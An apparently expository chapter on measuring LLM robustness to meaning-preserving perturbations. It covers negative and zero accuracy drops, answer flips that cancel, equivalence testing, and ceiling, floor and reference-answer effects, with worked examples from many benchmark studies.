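A model might also do better on perturbed questions because its developers trained it on similar ones. Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*. They fine-tuned (further trained) one copy of each model on ordinary programming tasks and another on the same tasks with typos, synonyms and rewritten sentences. They then tested the models on 161 Python problems, scoring each program by whether it passed a set of tests rather than by exact match.

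The table shows D in points, calculated from their scores. CodeLlama-7B appears twice because they ran it at two levels of numerical precision.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on ordinary data | Fine-tuned on perturbed data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StarCoderBase-1B | 12.3 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| StarCoderBase-3B | 17.1 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| CodeGen-2B | 9.6 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 25.5 | 10.0 | 3.7 |
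| CodeLlama-7B, half precision | 25.5 | 6.6 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 29.2 | 6.3 | 7.6 |

Fine-tuning on perturbed data made most drops smaller but left them positive. Only CodeGen-2B had a negative D, and its value was the same after fine-tuning on ordinary data, so the perturbed data does not explain the negative sign. The value is also only half a point below zero, which is less than one problem in 161 and could easily be due to chance.

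Most of the large reduction in D came from fine-tuning itself. Fine-tuning on ordinary data lowered the average D from 19.9 to 4.6 points, and fine-tuning on perturbed data lowered it to 3.1. Most of the additional 1.5-point reduction came from lower clean accuracy, which was on average 1.0 point lower with perturbed data than with ordinary data, while perturbed accuracy was only 0.5 points higher.

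The best check for this cause is to compare a copy of the model trained on ordinary data with one trained on perturbed data, but only someone who can train the model can do this. Others can test the model on a kind of alteration that its training data probably did not include. After fine-tuning on word-level changes, StarCoderBase-1B had a relative drop of 3.5% on similar changes but 15.2% on character-level ones. If a negative D disappears under an unfamiliar alteration, that would suggest the model had learned to handle a particular kind of noise.

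### An unlucky clean wording

The published wording is only one way to ask a question, and the model may happen to do badly on it. Ackerman and colleagues gave Llama2-Chat a passage about calculus and asked, in lower case, "is the derivative of a continuous function always continuous?" It answered "yes". When they put the question in capitals, it correctly answered "no". It was also right when they capitalised only the first letter and removed the question mark, but wrong when they put the question mark back. It also answered two paraphrases incorrectly.

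Capital letters add no information about calculus, so the correct answer is poor evidence that the model understood the question better. The model was right on two of the five altered versions and wrong on the original, so D for this question is −40 points.

Accuracy can also rise across a whole test. On TruthfulQA, Faghih and colleagues found that Qwen-3 4B scored 35.7% with the original wording and 38.6% on average over all wordings. Qwen-3 32B fell from 65.2% to 61.3% on the same test, so the paraphrases were not easier for every model. The original wording may have suited the smaller model badly, but the test has fewer than 400 questions, so part of that model's gain may be chance.

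A researcher can check for an unlucky wording by scoring several complete sets of paraphrases and treating the original as one more set. If the clean score is lower than every paraphrase set's score, the average over all the wordings is a better baseline. At least one set should come from a different writer, because a single model's style could make all its paraphrases easier in the same way.

### Why a negative value is not extra robustness

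If the altered questions are no easier than the originals, contain no hints and do not merely elicit answers in a format that suits the scorer, a negative D means that the model responded to an edit that should not matter. If the model had ignored the edit, D would be zero apart from chance. On 1,000 questions, a D of −4 or +4 points requires at least 40 changed answers, so both are evidence of sensitivity. Liu and colleagues likewise call CodeGen-2B's negative value weak robustness, because they define robustness as a drop close to zero in either direction.

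If the checks show instead that the questions became easier, the negative value is weak evidence about robustness, since any capable model should do better on easier questions.

One can reasonably object that a negative D is not a fault, because the model's sensitivity to perturbation does no harm to someone who cares only about accuracy on noisy questions. Suppose model X scores 80% on clean questions and 84% on perturbed ones, while model Y scores 82% on both. If a user's questions resemble the perturbed set, X will give that user 20 more right answers per 1,000 than Y.

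This user has good reason to choose X because its perturbed score is 84%, not because its D is −4. A model that scored 90% clean and 86% perturbed would be even better for this user, although its D would be +4. The advantage also depends on the kind of noise, since a model that gains accuracy from capital letters may still lose accuracy from typos.

Even on the right kind of input, higher accuracy can come with more wrong answers if the model is allowed to decline to answer. Faghih and colleagues had models paraphrase SimpleQA questions before answering them. GPT-3.5's share of right answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but because it declined far less often, its share of wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, or about nine extra wrong answers for each extra right one.

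## Reading a value of zero

A D of zero means that losses and gains were equal in number. It does not mean that there were none. Suppose a model scores 90% on both versions of a test:

| | Questions | Losses | Gains | D | Flip rate | 95% interval for D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No flips | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | −0.3 to 0.3 |
| Flips that cancel | 1,000 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 10% | −2.0 to 2.0 |
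| Test too small | 100 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10% | −6.2 to 6.2 |

The first row is good evidence that the alteration hardly affects whether the model is right. In the second row, the alteration turned 50 right answers into wrong ones and 50 wrong answers into right ones. In the third row, the true drop could be as large as six points. McNemar's test gives a p of 1 for both the second and third rows, so it can't be used to distinguish them. D can also be zero because the test questions are so easy or so hard that few answers can flip, which the next section covers.

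### Losses and gains that cancel

The flip rate is (b + c)/n, the share of questions whose answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Kondrup, Yang and colleagues (2026) define it this way in *StabilityBench* and use "degradation rate" for the share of right answers that become wrong. Faghih and colleagues use "flip rate" for that second share, so it helps to check which definition a paper uses.

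Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, give a small example in which all these measures differ. GPT-4o answered 39 of 50 reasoning questions correctly both before and after they relabeled the answer options. Five right answers became wrong, five wrong answers became right, and one wrong answer changed to a different wrong answer.

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
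| D | (5 − 5) / 50 | 0 |
| Flip rate | (5 + 5) / 50 | 20% |
| Right answers lost | 5 / 39 | 13% |
| Wrong answers corrected | 5 / 11 | 45% |
| Answers changed | 11 / 50 | 22% |

Some of these changes would have happened anyway, since four answers changed when Satla and Nagaraj repeated the original prompt. They also picked this case as an illustration after seeing the results, so their wider results are better evidence. Across 18 models at temperature zero, new labels changed 6.7 more answers per 100 than a plain repeat did, and reordering the options changed about 8 more. Across 13 other models, which they ran without setting a temperature, both figures were below 1.

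The noise floor matters especially when D is zero. If two clean runs also differed on about 100 questions, the 100 flips in the second row of the first table would be little evidence that the alteration had any effect.

A drop of exactly zero often hides flips. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, compared models with compressed copies, which store the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Here the model changes instead of the questions, but the paired table works the same way. In 145 of 1,707 comparisons, the copy had exactly the same accuracy as the original. In 128 of those 145, the two got different questions right, and the median flip rate across all 145 was 7.2%. The most extreme case had 34 losses and 34 gains on a test of 198 questions, so about a third of the results changed. Exact ties are more likely by chance on a test that small.

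### When a test finds no difference

McNemar's test can give a non-significant result even when the alteration has an effect, because there may be too few questions to detect it.

Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, distinguish a small effect from a test that cannot detect a small effect. They calculate the smallest true D that a test has an 80% chance of detecting at the 5% level. With a flip rate f and n questions, it is about

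2.80 × √(f / n)

This is the sample-size formula from the section on chance, rearranged and slightly simplified. At a flip rate of 10%, it gives a detectable minimum of 8.9 points for 100 questions, 4.0 for 500 and 2.8 for 1,000. Zhuang and colleagues compared four models with compressed copies on 500 questions from each of four tests. The largest of the 16 differences, 3.2 points, is below the detectable minimum if the flip rate was 10% but above it if the flip rate was 5%. They had not kept the results for individual questions, so they could not calculate the flip rate.

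To show that a change is small, a researcher needs an equivalence test. Unlike McNemar's test, it starts from the assumption that the true D is at least as large as some margin m in one direction or the other, and the results have to contradict that. The usual version is TOST, short for "two one-sided tests". One tests whether D is below m, the other tests whether D is above −m, and both must succeed at the 5% level. This happens exactly when the 90% interval for D lies between −m and m. In practice:

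1. Choose m, the largest change in accuracy that would not matter, and write it down with a reason before running anything.
2. Estimate the flip rate from a pilot run and work out how many questions the test needs.
3. Run both sets, and compute D and its standard error from the losses and gains.
4. Add and subtract 1.645 standard errors. If the whole interval lies within ±m, report that the two accuracies are equivalent within that margin. If it does not, report D and the interval without claiming equivalence.

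Here is the result for a margin of 2 points. Models A and B, from the section on chance, each lost one point on 1,000 questions.

| | Losses | Gains | D | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Equivalent within ±2? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flips that cancel, 1,000 questions | 50 | 50 | 0 | −1.6 to 1.6 | No | Yes |
| Test too small, 100 questions | 5 | 5 | 0 | −5.2 to 5.2 | No | No |
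| Model A | 40 | 30 | 1.0 | −0.4 to 2.4 | No | No |
| Model B | 10 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 to 1.5 | Yes | Yes |

Model A's result is inconclusive, because the drop could be zero or could exceed the margin. Model B's drop is real but too small to matter by the chosen standard. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, has four cases like Model B's. Each model did significantly better in one language than in the other, but the gaps were at most 4.8 points, within a margin of 10.

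The first row passes even though 100 results flipped, because an equivalence test on D compares only average accuracy. Passing it therefore does not show that the model gives the same answers. If no results flip, the rule of three applies instead, and 150 questions are just enough to put the true D within ±2 points.

The first row was also lucky. Even if the true D were zero, D would land close enough to zero to pass in only about one repeat in four. For an 80% chance of passing when the true D is zero, the test needs about

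n = 8.56 × f / m²

questions, with f and m as fractions. At a flip rate of 10%, that is about 2,100 questions for a margin of 2 points and 8,600 for a margin of 1. If the true D isn't zero, it takes more.

Singh gives smaller numbers, such as 2,164 questions for MMLU at a margin of 2 points and a typical flip rate of 14%. Singh's formula uses 6.18 in place of 8.56, which would be right if D could miss the margin on only one side. D can miss it on either side, so 2,164 questions give a 60% chance of passing, and the intended 80% requires about 3,000.

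Many published comparisons are inconclusive, like model A's. In Singh's collection, 1,207 of the 1,707 comparisons (71%) showed neither a significant difference nor equivalence within 2 points. Singh also checked 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original and found none with a margin stated in advance.

The margin needs a reason because anyone who picks it after seeing the interval can choose one wide enough to contain it. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used a margin of 3 points on a 100-point quality scale because human raters typically disagree by more than that, and it also reported the results for 5 and 7. For D, the reason should come from the intended use. A margin of 2 points accepts up to 20 extra wrong answers per 1,000. *NOLLI*'s margin of 10 would be far too wide for most robustness claims, because researchers report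 many smaller drops as evidence of fragility.

For researchers who care only about losses, *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) proposes a one-sided McNemar's test, which is better at detecting a drop because it does not also test for an improvement. It is still a test for a difference, so a non-significant result does not show that accuracy stayed the same. Researchers can rule out a drop larger than m only if the upper end of the 90% interval for the drop is below m.

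### Meaningless text before the question

Zhang and colleagues studied cancelling flips in detail in *The Illusion of Robustness*. They generated random strings of three to eight letters, removed any that are common in English, and joined the rest into ten texts of 10,000 tokens each. They placed these texts before test questions. The strings are meaningless and the questions are unchanged, so a change in accuracy cannot come from a hint or clearer wording.

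Eight models answered 190 questions from GPQA (graduate-level science) and 500 each from MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions from many fields) and SimpleQA. Each model answered every question 20 times without added text and twice with each of the ten texts, at a temperature of 1. The models used no reasoning before answering, or as little as their settings allowed. GPT-5.4-mini graded the answers, so the scores are not exact match.

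For question i, let Δᵢ be the share of right answers with the added text minus the share without it. A question that goes from 18 right out of 20 to 8 out of 20 has a Δᵢ of −0.5. Zhang and colleagues define two measures:

- **Instability** is the average of |Δᵢ| over all questions.
- **Worst-tail degradation** is the average fall in the share of right answers over the tenth of questions with the lowest Δᵢ.

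D is the negative of the average Δᵢ, so gains offset losses in D but not in instability. If a model answered each question only once per version, instability would equal the flip rate.

Both measures come out above zero even if the added text has no effect. A model with a 75% chance of answering a question correctly might be right 14 times in one set of 20 attempts and 16 times in another. Instability counts that difference whether accuracy rises or falls, and worst-tail degradation selects the questions where accuracy happened to fall most. To estimate this noise, Zhang and colleagues drew both sets of answers at random from those given without added text. They did this 1,000 times and subtracted the average result from the measured value.

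GPT-4.1's accuracy on MMLU-Pro was 78.0%, and adding text changed it by 0.0 points. Its measured instability was 6.5%, or 4.3% after subtracting 2.2 points for noise. Its worst-tail degradation, the fall in the chance of a right answer on the 50 worst-hit questions of 500, was 30.7 points, or 19.7 after subtracting 11.0 for noise. As a check, Zhang and colleagues used one set of answers to choose the questions and another to measure the fall. They found a fall of 23.5 points, with a 95% interval of 14.3 to 33.7, so bad luck alone does not explain it.

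The table gives D, instability and worst-tail degradation on two of the tests, with the last two corrected for noise.

| Model | MMLU-Pro: D | Instability | Worst tail | GPQA: D | Instability | Worst tail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 | −0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 | 0.8 | 6.2 | 21.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 | 0.9 | 5.6 | 22.7 |
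| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 7.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | −0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 | −0.6 | 6.6 | 22.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 | 3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 | −8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

Across all four tests, accuracy changed by less than one point in 21 of the 32 combinations of model and test. Some small overall changes occurred alongside very large changes on subsets of the questions. On SimpleQA, for example, Mistral Large 3 lost 1.8 points overall but 51.6 points on the worst-hit tenth of questions.

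The noise correction sometimes subtracts too much. Uncorrected instability is always at least |D|, but gpt-oss-120b on GPQA has a D of 2.1 and a corrected instability of 1.2. Noise adds less to |Δᵢ| when the added text has a real effect on a question than when it has none. The correction subtracts the full no-effect amount, so the corrected figures are probably a little low.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 8.5 points on GPQA from text that contained no science. Its instability of 13.6% was the highest in the study, and its worst-hit tenth of questions still lost 21.5 points. Its negative D therefore shows sensitivity rather than extra robustness.

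The affected questions differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA, the average correlation between two models' values of Δᵢ was 0.00. Noisy measurements could produce this result, so Zhang and colleagues split each model's answers in half and compared the halves. On MMLU-Pro, a model's two halves had an average correlation of 0.73. They calculate that a true correlation of 0.30 between models would still have been measured as at least 0.22. Researchers therefore can't use one model to find fragile questions and assume that another model will fail on the same ones. The result is also evidence against the idea that the affected questions are badly written, as is the finding that questions other models labeled ambiguous were no more likely to be affected.

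A model's own uncertainty better predicted which answers would change. Answers changed more on questions the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong without added text, though this inconsistency did not predict whether they would improve. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) similarly found that losses were concentrated where a model's top two choices were close.

Few users paste 10,000 tokens of random letters into a prompt, so the exact figures are weak evidence about ordinary use. But GPT-5.4 was also unstable after random web pages and after a conversation about other test questions, and even ten tokens of random strings had some effect. Letting GPT-4.1 write out its steps before answering cut its instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3% to 1.3% and its worst-tail degradation from 19.7 to 6.4 points.

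### Paraphrases and swapped words

Rewording a question can also turn right answers wrong and wrong answers right, and these flips cancel in the accuracy score. Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on their checked paraphrases of questions from SimpleQA, TruthfulQA, GSM8K and MATH-500. Accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 points and never by more than 7.3. They also report a mismatch rate of up to 23%. This is the share of questions where the result for the original wording differs from the most common result across all the wordings.

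On the two mathematics tests, an answer is either right or wrong, so the mismatch rate is a flip rate. On SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, Faghih and colleagues also recorded whether the model declined to answer, so the mismatch rate there also includes changes from a wrong answer to no answer, which are not flips. The losses and gains below come from their published percentages.

| Model and test | Questions | Losses | Gains | D | Flip rate | Mismatch rate |
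| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, MATH-500 | 144 | 7 | 7 | 0.0 | 9.7% | 9.7% |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 1,040 | 45 | 46 | −0.1 | 8.8% | 13.9% |
| Qwen-3 1.7B, TruthfulQA | 385 | 22 | 22 | 0.0 | 11.4% | 23.1% |
| Qwen-3 0.6B, MATH-500 | 129 | 18 | 12 | 4.7 | 23.3% | 23.3% |

Faghih and colleagues single out the Qwen-3 1.7B result because accuracy stayed the same while 23.1% of results changed. About half of those changes were between a wrong answer and no answer. Correctness changed on 11.4% of questions, which is still high for a D of zero. For Qwen-3 0.6B, correctness changed on 23% of questions, but that model is very small, the test was short, and accuracy also fell by 4.7 points.

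GPT-4.1's result on SimpleQA is close to the invented example of 50 losses and 50 gains. Chance probably explains only part of it, since repeating the same wording changed at most 4.9% of outcomes when Faghih and colleagues separately checked three models. Their comparison may also understate the effect of a single paraphrase, because taking the most common result hides occasional failures. Qwen-3 0.6B answered 47.6% of GSM8K questions correctly in some wordings and incorrectly in others.

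Larger models were more stable on mathematics. The mismatch rate on GSM8K fell from 17.7% for the smallest Qwen-3 model to 4.1% for the largest. There was no such trend on SimpleQA, where the largest model still had a rate of 15.0%.

Even a single swapped word can have this effect. *perturber* previews a study in which one alteration replaces words in ARC-Challenge questions with easily confused ones. The net change in accuracy was close to zero for every model, but about fifty answers changed for each. The researchers took the option the model scored highest, without having it write an answer, so random variation between runs should be small. However, the preview doesn't give the losses and gains separately, and some swaps may have made a question harder to understand.

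### When cancelling flips do no harm

For some uses, only average accuracy matters, and 50 losses with 50 gains make no difference because the number of wrong answers is the same. Suppose a company uses a model to sort a million old support messages by topic to see which topics are most common. Each error does about the same harm, and nobody relies on the label of any particular message. If the messages resemble the test questions, a D of zero with a narrow interval is all the company needs to know.

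Even for such uses, a zero may not hold on easier or harder questions, because it depends on the balance of right and wrong answers on the clean test. In the invented example, the model lost 50 of its 900 right answers (5.6%) and corrected 50 of its 100 wrong ones (50%). At the same rates, on an easier test with a clean accuracy of 95%, the model would lose about 53 right answers and correct 25 wrong ones per 1,000 questions, for a D of +2.8. On a harder test with a clean accuracy of 80%, it would lose about 44 and correct 100, for a D of −5.6.

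The reply fails when some errors do more harm than others. A newly right answer about a vitamin does not make up for a newly wrong one about a drug dose. Kondrup and colleagues, who tested models on health questions, argue that flips in both directions are unacceptable in critical settings even if accuracy barely changes.

A drop of zero is also misleading when people rely on particular answers. Suppose a team has checked a model's 900 right answers and then changes the layout of its prompts. If 50 of those answers become wrong and 50 wrong answers become right, the drop is zero. The team still has to recheck all 900 answers to find the 50 new errors, and the gains don't reduce that work.

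Faghih and colleagues also argue from fairness, because people word questions differently and some are less fluent than others. This argument is weaker when D is zero, because neither wording then does better on average. But an office that must treat identical applications alike still has a problem if its decisions depend on how applicants phrase their requests.

Flips are especially harmful in tasks with several steps, such as those a model performs as an agent. Zhang and colleagues point out that one changed step can trigger an irreversible action or affect later decisions. Losses also matter more than gains when every step has to be right, because a single loss ruins a task that would have succeeded, while a single gain rescues a failing task only if no other step was wrong.

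## High baselines, ceilings and floors

The same D can reflect very different amounts of damage, depending on the clean score. A model that scores near 100% may lose only two points from an alteration that would lower its score by eleven on a harder test. A model that scores near zero or chance level may lose almost nothing, however badly the alteration affects it.

### What the clean score allows

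Let A be the clean accuracy and P the perturbed accuracy, both as fractions. P lies between 0 and 1, so D = A − P lies between A − 1 and A. A model with a clean accuracy of 99% can gain at most 1 point and lose up to 99, while a model at 5% can gain up to 95 points and lose at most 5.

A high clean score limits gains and leaves room for losses. It also makes cancelling flips less of a problem, because the flip rate equals D plus twice the rate of gains. On 1,000 questions with a clean accuracy of 99%, only ten wrong answers could become right, so at most 20 answers can have flipped if D is zero. With a clean accuracy of 70%, up to 600 could have flipped.

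A model with a high baseline can still lose many points. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) tested models working as scientific agents over several turns. GPT-5.6 had a clean accuracy of 96.41% and lost 31.06 points when the researchers introduced invalid premises. GPT-5.5 started slightly lower, at 94.82%, and lost less. However, an invalid premise changes the problem, so this was not a meaning-preserving perturbation.

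### Equal damage, unequal drops

If a ceiling leaves so much room for losses, why do mild alterations barely lower a high score? One explanation is that easy questions leave a wide margin before the answer fails. Suppose that each question has a margin, which is how much disturbance the model can take before it gets the question wrong. Questions that it already gets wrong have negative margins. If the margins follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation 1, clean accuracy is Φ(μ), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. An alteration that lowers every margin by s then gives

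D = Φ(μ) − Φ(μ − s)

The table shows D in points for three clean accuracies and three amounts of damage.

| Clean accuracy | μ | D when s = 0.3 | D when s = 1 | D when s = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 98% | 2.05 | 2.0 | 12.6 | 45.9 |
| 70% | 0.52 | 11.1 | 38.3 | 63.0 |
| 5% | −1.64 | 2.4 | 4.6 | 5.0 |

When s is 0.3, accuracy falls from 98% to 96.0%, from 70% to 58.9%, and from 5% to 2.6%. In all three cases, the alteration reduces each question's margin by the same amount. But only about 2% of questions have margins small enough for it to turn a right answer into a wrong one when the baseline is 98%, compared with about 11% when the baseline is 70%.

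A model with a baseline accuracy of 98% can still show a large drop under a stronger alteration, but a model with a baseline of 5% cannot lose more than 5 points under any alteration. A small D near the ceiling is therefore weak evidence of robustness to stronger alterations, and near the floor it is weak evidence of robustness to any alteration.

Measuring the difference in log-odds instead of percentage points reduces the distortion. When s is 0.3, the log-odds differences for the three clean accuracies are 0.71, 0.49 and 0.68, which are much closer to equal than 2.0, 11.1 and 2.4 points. But damage that changed no answers doesn't show up on any scale.

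*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) gives an example of such hidden damage. GPT-2 small, an early language model, read four words followed by the first three of them again, and had to supply the fourth. Its exact-match accuracy was 99.5%. Instead of altering the text, Huang then switched off attention heads, parts of the network that carry information between words. Switching off one of the five most important heads multiplied the probability of the right word by about 0.66 on average. The typical probability was initially about 0.44, so it would fall to about 0.29. Exact-match accuracy falls only if another word becomes more probable than the right one.

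The margin model assumes that an alteration damages every question equally, which may be too simple. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, random text affected uncertain questions more, though the correlation was modest (0.21 when they measured uncertainty and change on separate answers). The correlation also appeared on the log-odds scale, so it did not arise only because uncertain questions have more room to change. If alterations do less damage to questions that a model answers with high certainty, part of a small D near the ceiling is real robustness.

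### Does mastery bring robustness?

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* that once a question is easy for a model, it stays easy however it is presented. They tested nine open-weight models on 100 questions from each of six datasets, ranging from film-review sentiment (IMDB) and yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ) to GPQA.

Each model answered each question under 24 configurations, which combined two paraphrases of the prompt, two or four worked examples, two temperatures, and three noise settings. The noise settings were no noise, tabs or similar characters in place of spaces, and random strings around the prompt. A model counted as consistent on a question only if all 24 answers matched. Across the 54 combinations of model and dataset, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency.

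High accuracy makes some consistency inevitable, so Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compared their results with a random baseline. If a model with accuracy p is right under each configuration independently with probability p, it is right under all 24 with probability p²⁴. At 97% accuracy, this baseline is about 48%. On IMDB, where every model scored between 95% and 97%, the baseline ranged from 33% to 54%, while actual consistency ranged from 81% to 94%.

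They conclude that robustness research may deserve less emphasis and that very high performance on a task suggests a model is ready for use on it. Drawing that conclusion from these numbers presents two difficulties.

The baseline is too easy to beat because it treats every question as equally hard. A model that always got the same 97 of 100 questions right, and always gave the same wrong answers to the other 3, would be fully consistent. Real errors do cluster. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) generated about 100,000 versions of each of several school mathematics problems by changing names and numbers. In one problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. Beating the baseline therefore shows that some questions are harder than others, which would be true even if the alterations had no effect.

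The other difficulty is that accuracy in the main analysis is an average over all 24 configurations, including the noisy ones. A model that scored well on clean prompts and badly on noisy ones would have a mediocre average and fit the trend, so someone who knows only the clean score cannot use the trend to predict D. At very high averages, consistency follows from arithmetic. If 99% of a model's answers are right, at most 24% of questions can have a wrong answer, so the model must answer at least 76% of questions correctly under every configuration.

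The study's own data also include models with similar accuracy and very different consistency. On BoolQ, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b differed by one point in accuracy, but the first gave consistent answers on 78% of questions and the second on 56%. With 100 questions, that difference in consistency is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. In *AgentPerturb*, the two models with equal clean scores had different drops in accuracy, and the ranking of models by robustness also changed from one benchmark to the other.

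These differences are compatible with the trend explaining 92.4% of the variance in consistency. Average accuracy ranged from 45% on GPQA to 97% on IMDB, and a trend over such a wide range can explain most of the variance but be of little use for comparing two models with similar scores. For example, if the standard deviation of consistency across all the combinations were 25 points, the unexplained 7.6% of the variance would leave a standard deviation of about 7 points around the trend.

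*Brittlebench* takes nearly the opposite view of saturated tests. On MMLU and GPQA, it attributes more than half of the variation in right and wrong results to differences between versions of the same question, and the rest to differences between questions. It suggests that many models have reached similar competence on these tests and now differ mainly in their robustness to surface changes. It concludes that robustness "cannot be inferred from mean performance alone".

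Saturation is a doubtful explanation for the pattern on GPQA, where the nine models Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested averaged only 45%. Guessing could also produce the pattern, because if a model guessed afresh every time, nearly all the variation in its results would be between versions of the same question. *Brittlebench* ran each version once and acknowledges that it cannot separate random variation from the effect of the prompt.

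The evidence suggests that models tend to be more stable on tasks they do well, but it doesn't justify skipping the robustness test when the clean score is high.

### Saturated tests

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a test saturated when the top models' scores are too close to separate statistically and are approaching the highest level observed. It calls a test stagnated when the scores are close but could still rise. It rated 29 of the 60 language model tests it examined as highly or very highly saturated.

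That count is rough because it depends on how uncertainty is calculated. To stop very large tests from dominating the analysis, Akhtar and colleagues calculate uncertainty as if a test with n questions had only √n. A test with 10,000 questions is treated as having 100, which makes its top models look harder to separate. When they used the full number of questions, only 18.3% of tests stayed in the same saturation band (out of five), although the order of the tests changed little (a rank correlation of 0.92).

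They also stress that saturation is not always bad, since it can mean that models have mastered the task. It is a problem when the test has merely lost the ability to distinguish between models. Kim and colleagues found that differences can remain even above 99.9% accuracy. On one problem, gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.0254% of versions and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 0.0614%, which is 2.4 times as high. These figures are for majority votes over 16 answers, so they exclude most random slips. A test with 1,000 questions would usually show no errors for either model.

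Saturation also makes comparisons of D misleading. In the margin model with s at 0.3, a model with 97% clean accuracy loses 2.7 points and one with 99% loses 1.1. The first drop is more than twice as large, although the alteration does equal damage to both. Ranking strong models by D on a saturated test may therefore largely repeat their ranking by clean accuracy.

### Wrong reference answers

The best possible score on a test is often below 100%, because some reference answers are wrong or some questions have no clear answer. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow et al. (2025) gave questions from fifteen older tests to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model missed. They estimated that about 5% of GSM8K questions have errors, and they removed 26 of the 300 they sampled because they were badly written. On reading tests, they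 found problems with up to 30% of questions. These figures are minimums, because the method doesn't catch a faulty question if every model agrees with its reference answer.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) identifies a GSM8K question whose reference answer is 150 when the correct answer is 240. The reference answer effectively assumes that someone called Nancy eats one apple a day. Newer tests have similar faults. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) found that the reference answers in a test of tax calculations ignored an instruction not to let one line fall below zero. Correcting this changed 27 of 300 answers.

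Wrong reference answers have a small effect on D but a large effect on some of the scales meant to correct for a ceiling. Suppose a model gets 5 of 1,000 questions wrong when the questions are clean and 15 wrong when they are perturbed. Now suppose 50 of the reference answers, spread at random, are wrong and the model never matches them.

| | Scored wrong, clean | Scored wrong, perturbed | D | Ratio of error rates |
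| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All references right | 5 | 15 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 50 references wrong | about 55 | about 64 | 0.95 | 1.2 |

The alteration tripled the model's errors, but the faulty test shows an increase of only about a sixth. D hardly changes because the same 50 questions are scored as errors in both runs.

A wrong reference answer can also reverse the sign for a single question. For example, the reference might be 150 when the correct answer is 240. If a model gives a memorised 150 to the original question and correctly works out 240 after a rewording, exact match counts the change as a loss. If it answers 240 to the original and mistakenly answers 150 to the perturbed version, exact match counts the change as a gain.

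Researchers should check the reference answers before they interpret the last few points below 100%. In an audit for *From Small to Large*, Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 125 medical questions for doubtful reference answers, and a second reviewer agreed despite being told to defend the published answers. Removing these questions raised all twelve models' accuracy by two to three points and barely changed their ranking. The audit relied on models, so clinicians would still need to confirm it.

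Models still make errors after the reference answers are corrected. Vendrow and colleagues found that no leading model scored 100% on most of their fifteen corrected tests. In one question, someone who can't find a spoon stirs their coffee with a pen. Asked what "got full of ink", most models chose the pen instead of the coffee.

### Drops near the floor

A model that gets almost everything wrong has little accuracy to lose. GPT-4.1 scored 3.8% on Humanity's Last Exam in Zhang and colleagues' tests, so its accuracy could have fallen by at most 3.8 points. Its instability, the average change per question in either direction, was 1.0%, compared with 4.3% on MMLU-Pro. Zhang and colleagues warn that such a low figure may partly reflect the floor. In Huang's arithmetic test, GPT-2 small answered none of 200 addition questions correctly, so no damage to the model could have produced a positive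 D.

Some published robustness measures can give high scores to models whose accuracy is near zero. ToRR, a benchmark of reasoning about tables, measures robustness by how little a model's score on each question varies between versions of the question, so a model that is wrong on every version counts as fully robust on that question. In ToRR results reproduced by Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, Llama 3.1-8B had an accuracy of 4% on one financial test and a robustness of 63%, the highest of fourteen models. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the most accurate at 47%, had a robustness of 59%.

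On multiple-choice tests the floor is the guessing rate. If a model knows the answer to a share K of the questions and guesses among k options on the rest, its accuracy is

A = K + (1 − K) / k

D therefore equals the fall in K multiplied by 1 − 1/k. With four options, a model that loses its knowledge of 10% of the questions has a D of only 7.5 points, because it guesses a quarter of them correctly. With two options, D is 5 points. A model that scores 25.7% with four options would lose only 0.7 points on average if it lost all its knowledge.

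Low clean scores matter for Kostić and colleagues' finding that larger models lost more accuracy on MMLU when synonyms replaced words. The three smallest models had clean scores of 13.3%, 25.7% and 38.8%, and their drops were −0.3, 0.9 and 2.7 points. Two of the three scored too low to lose much accuracy. The published scores of the 17 open-weight models reproduce the reported correlation of 0.84 between the logarithm of model size and the drop D, but leaving out the three smallest models lowers it to about 0.64.

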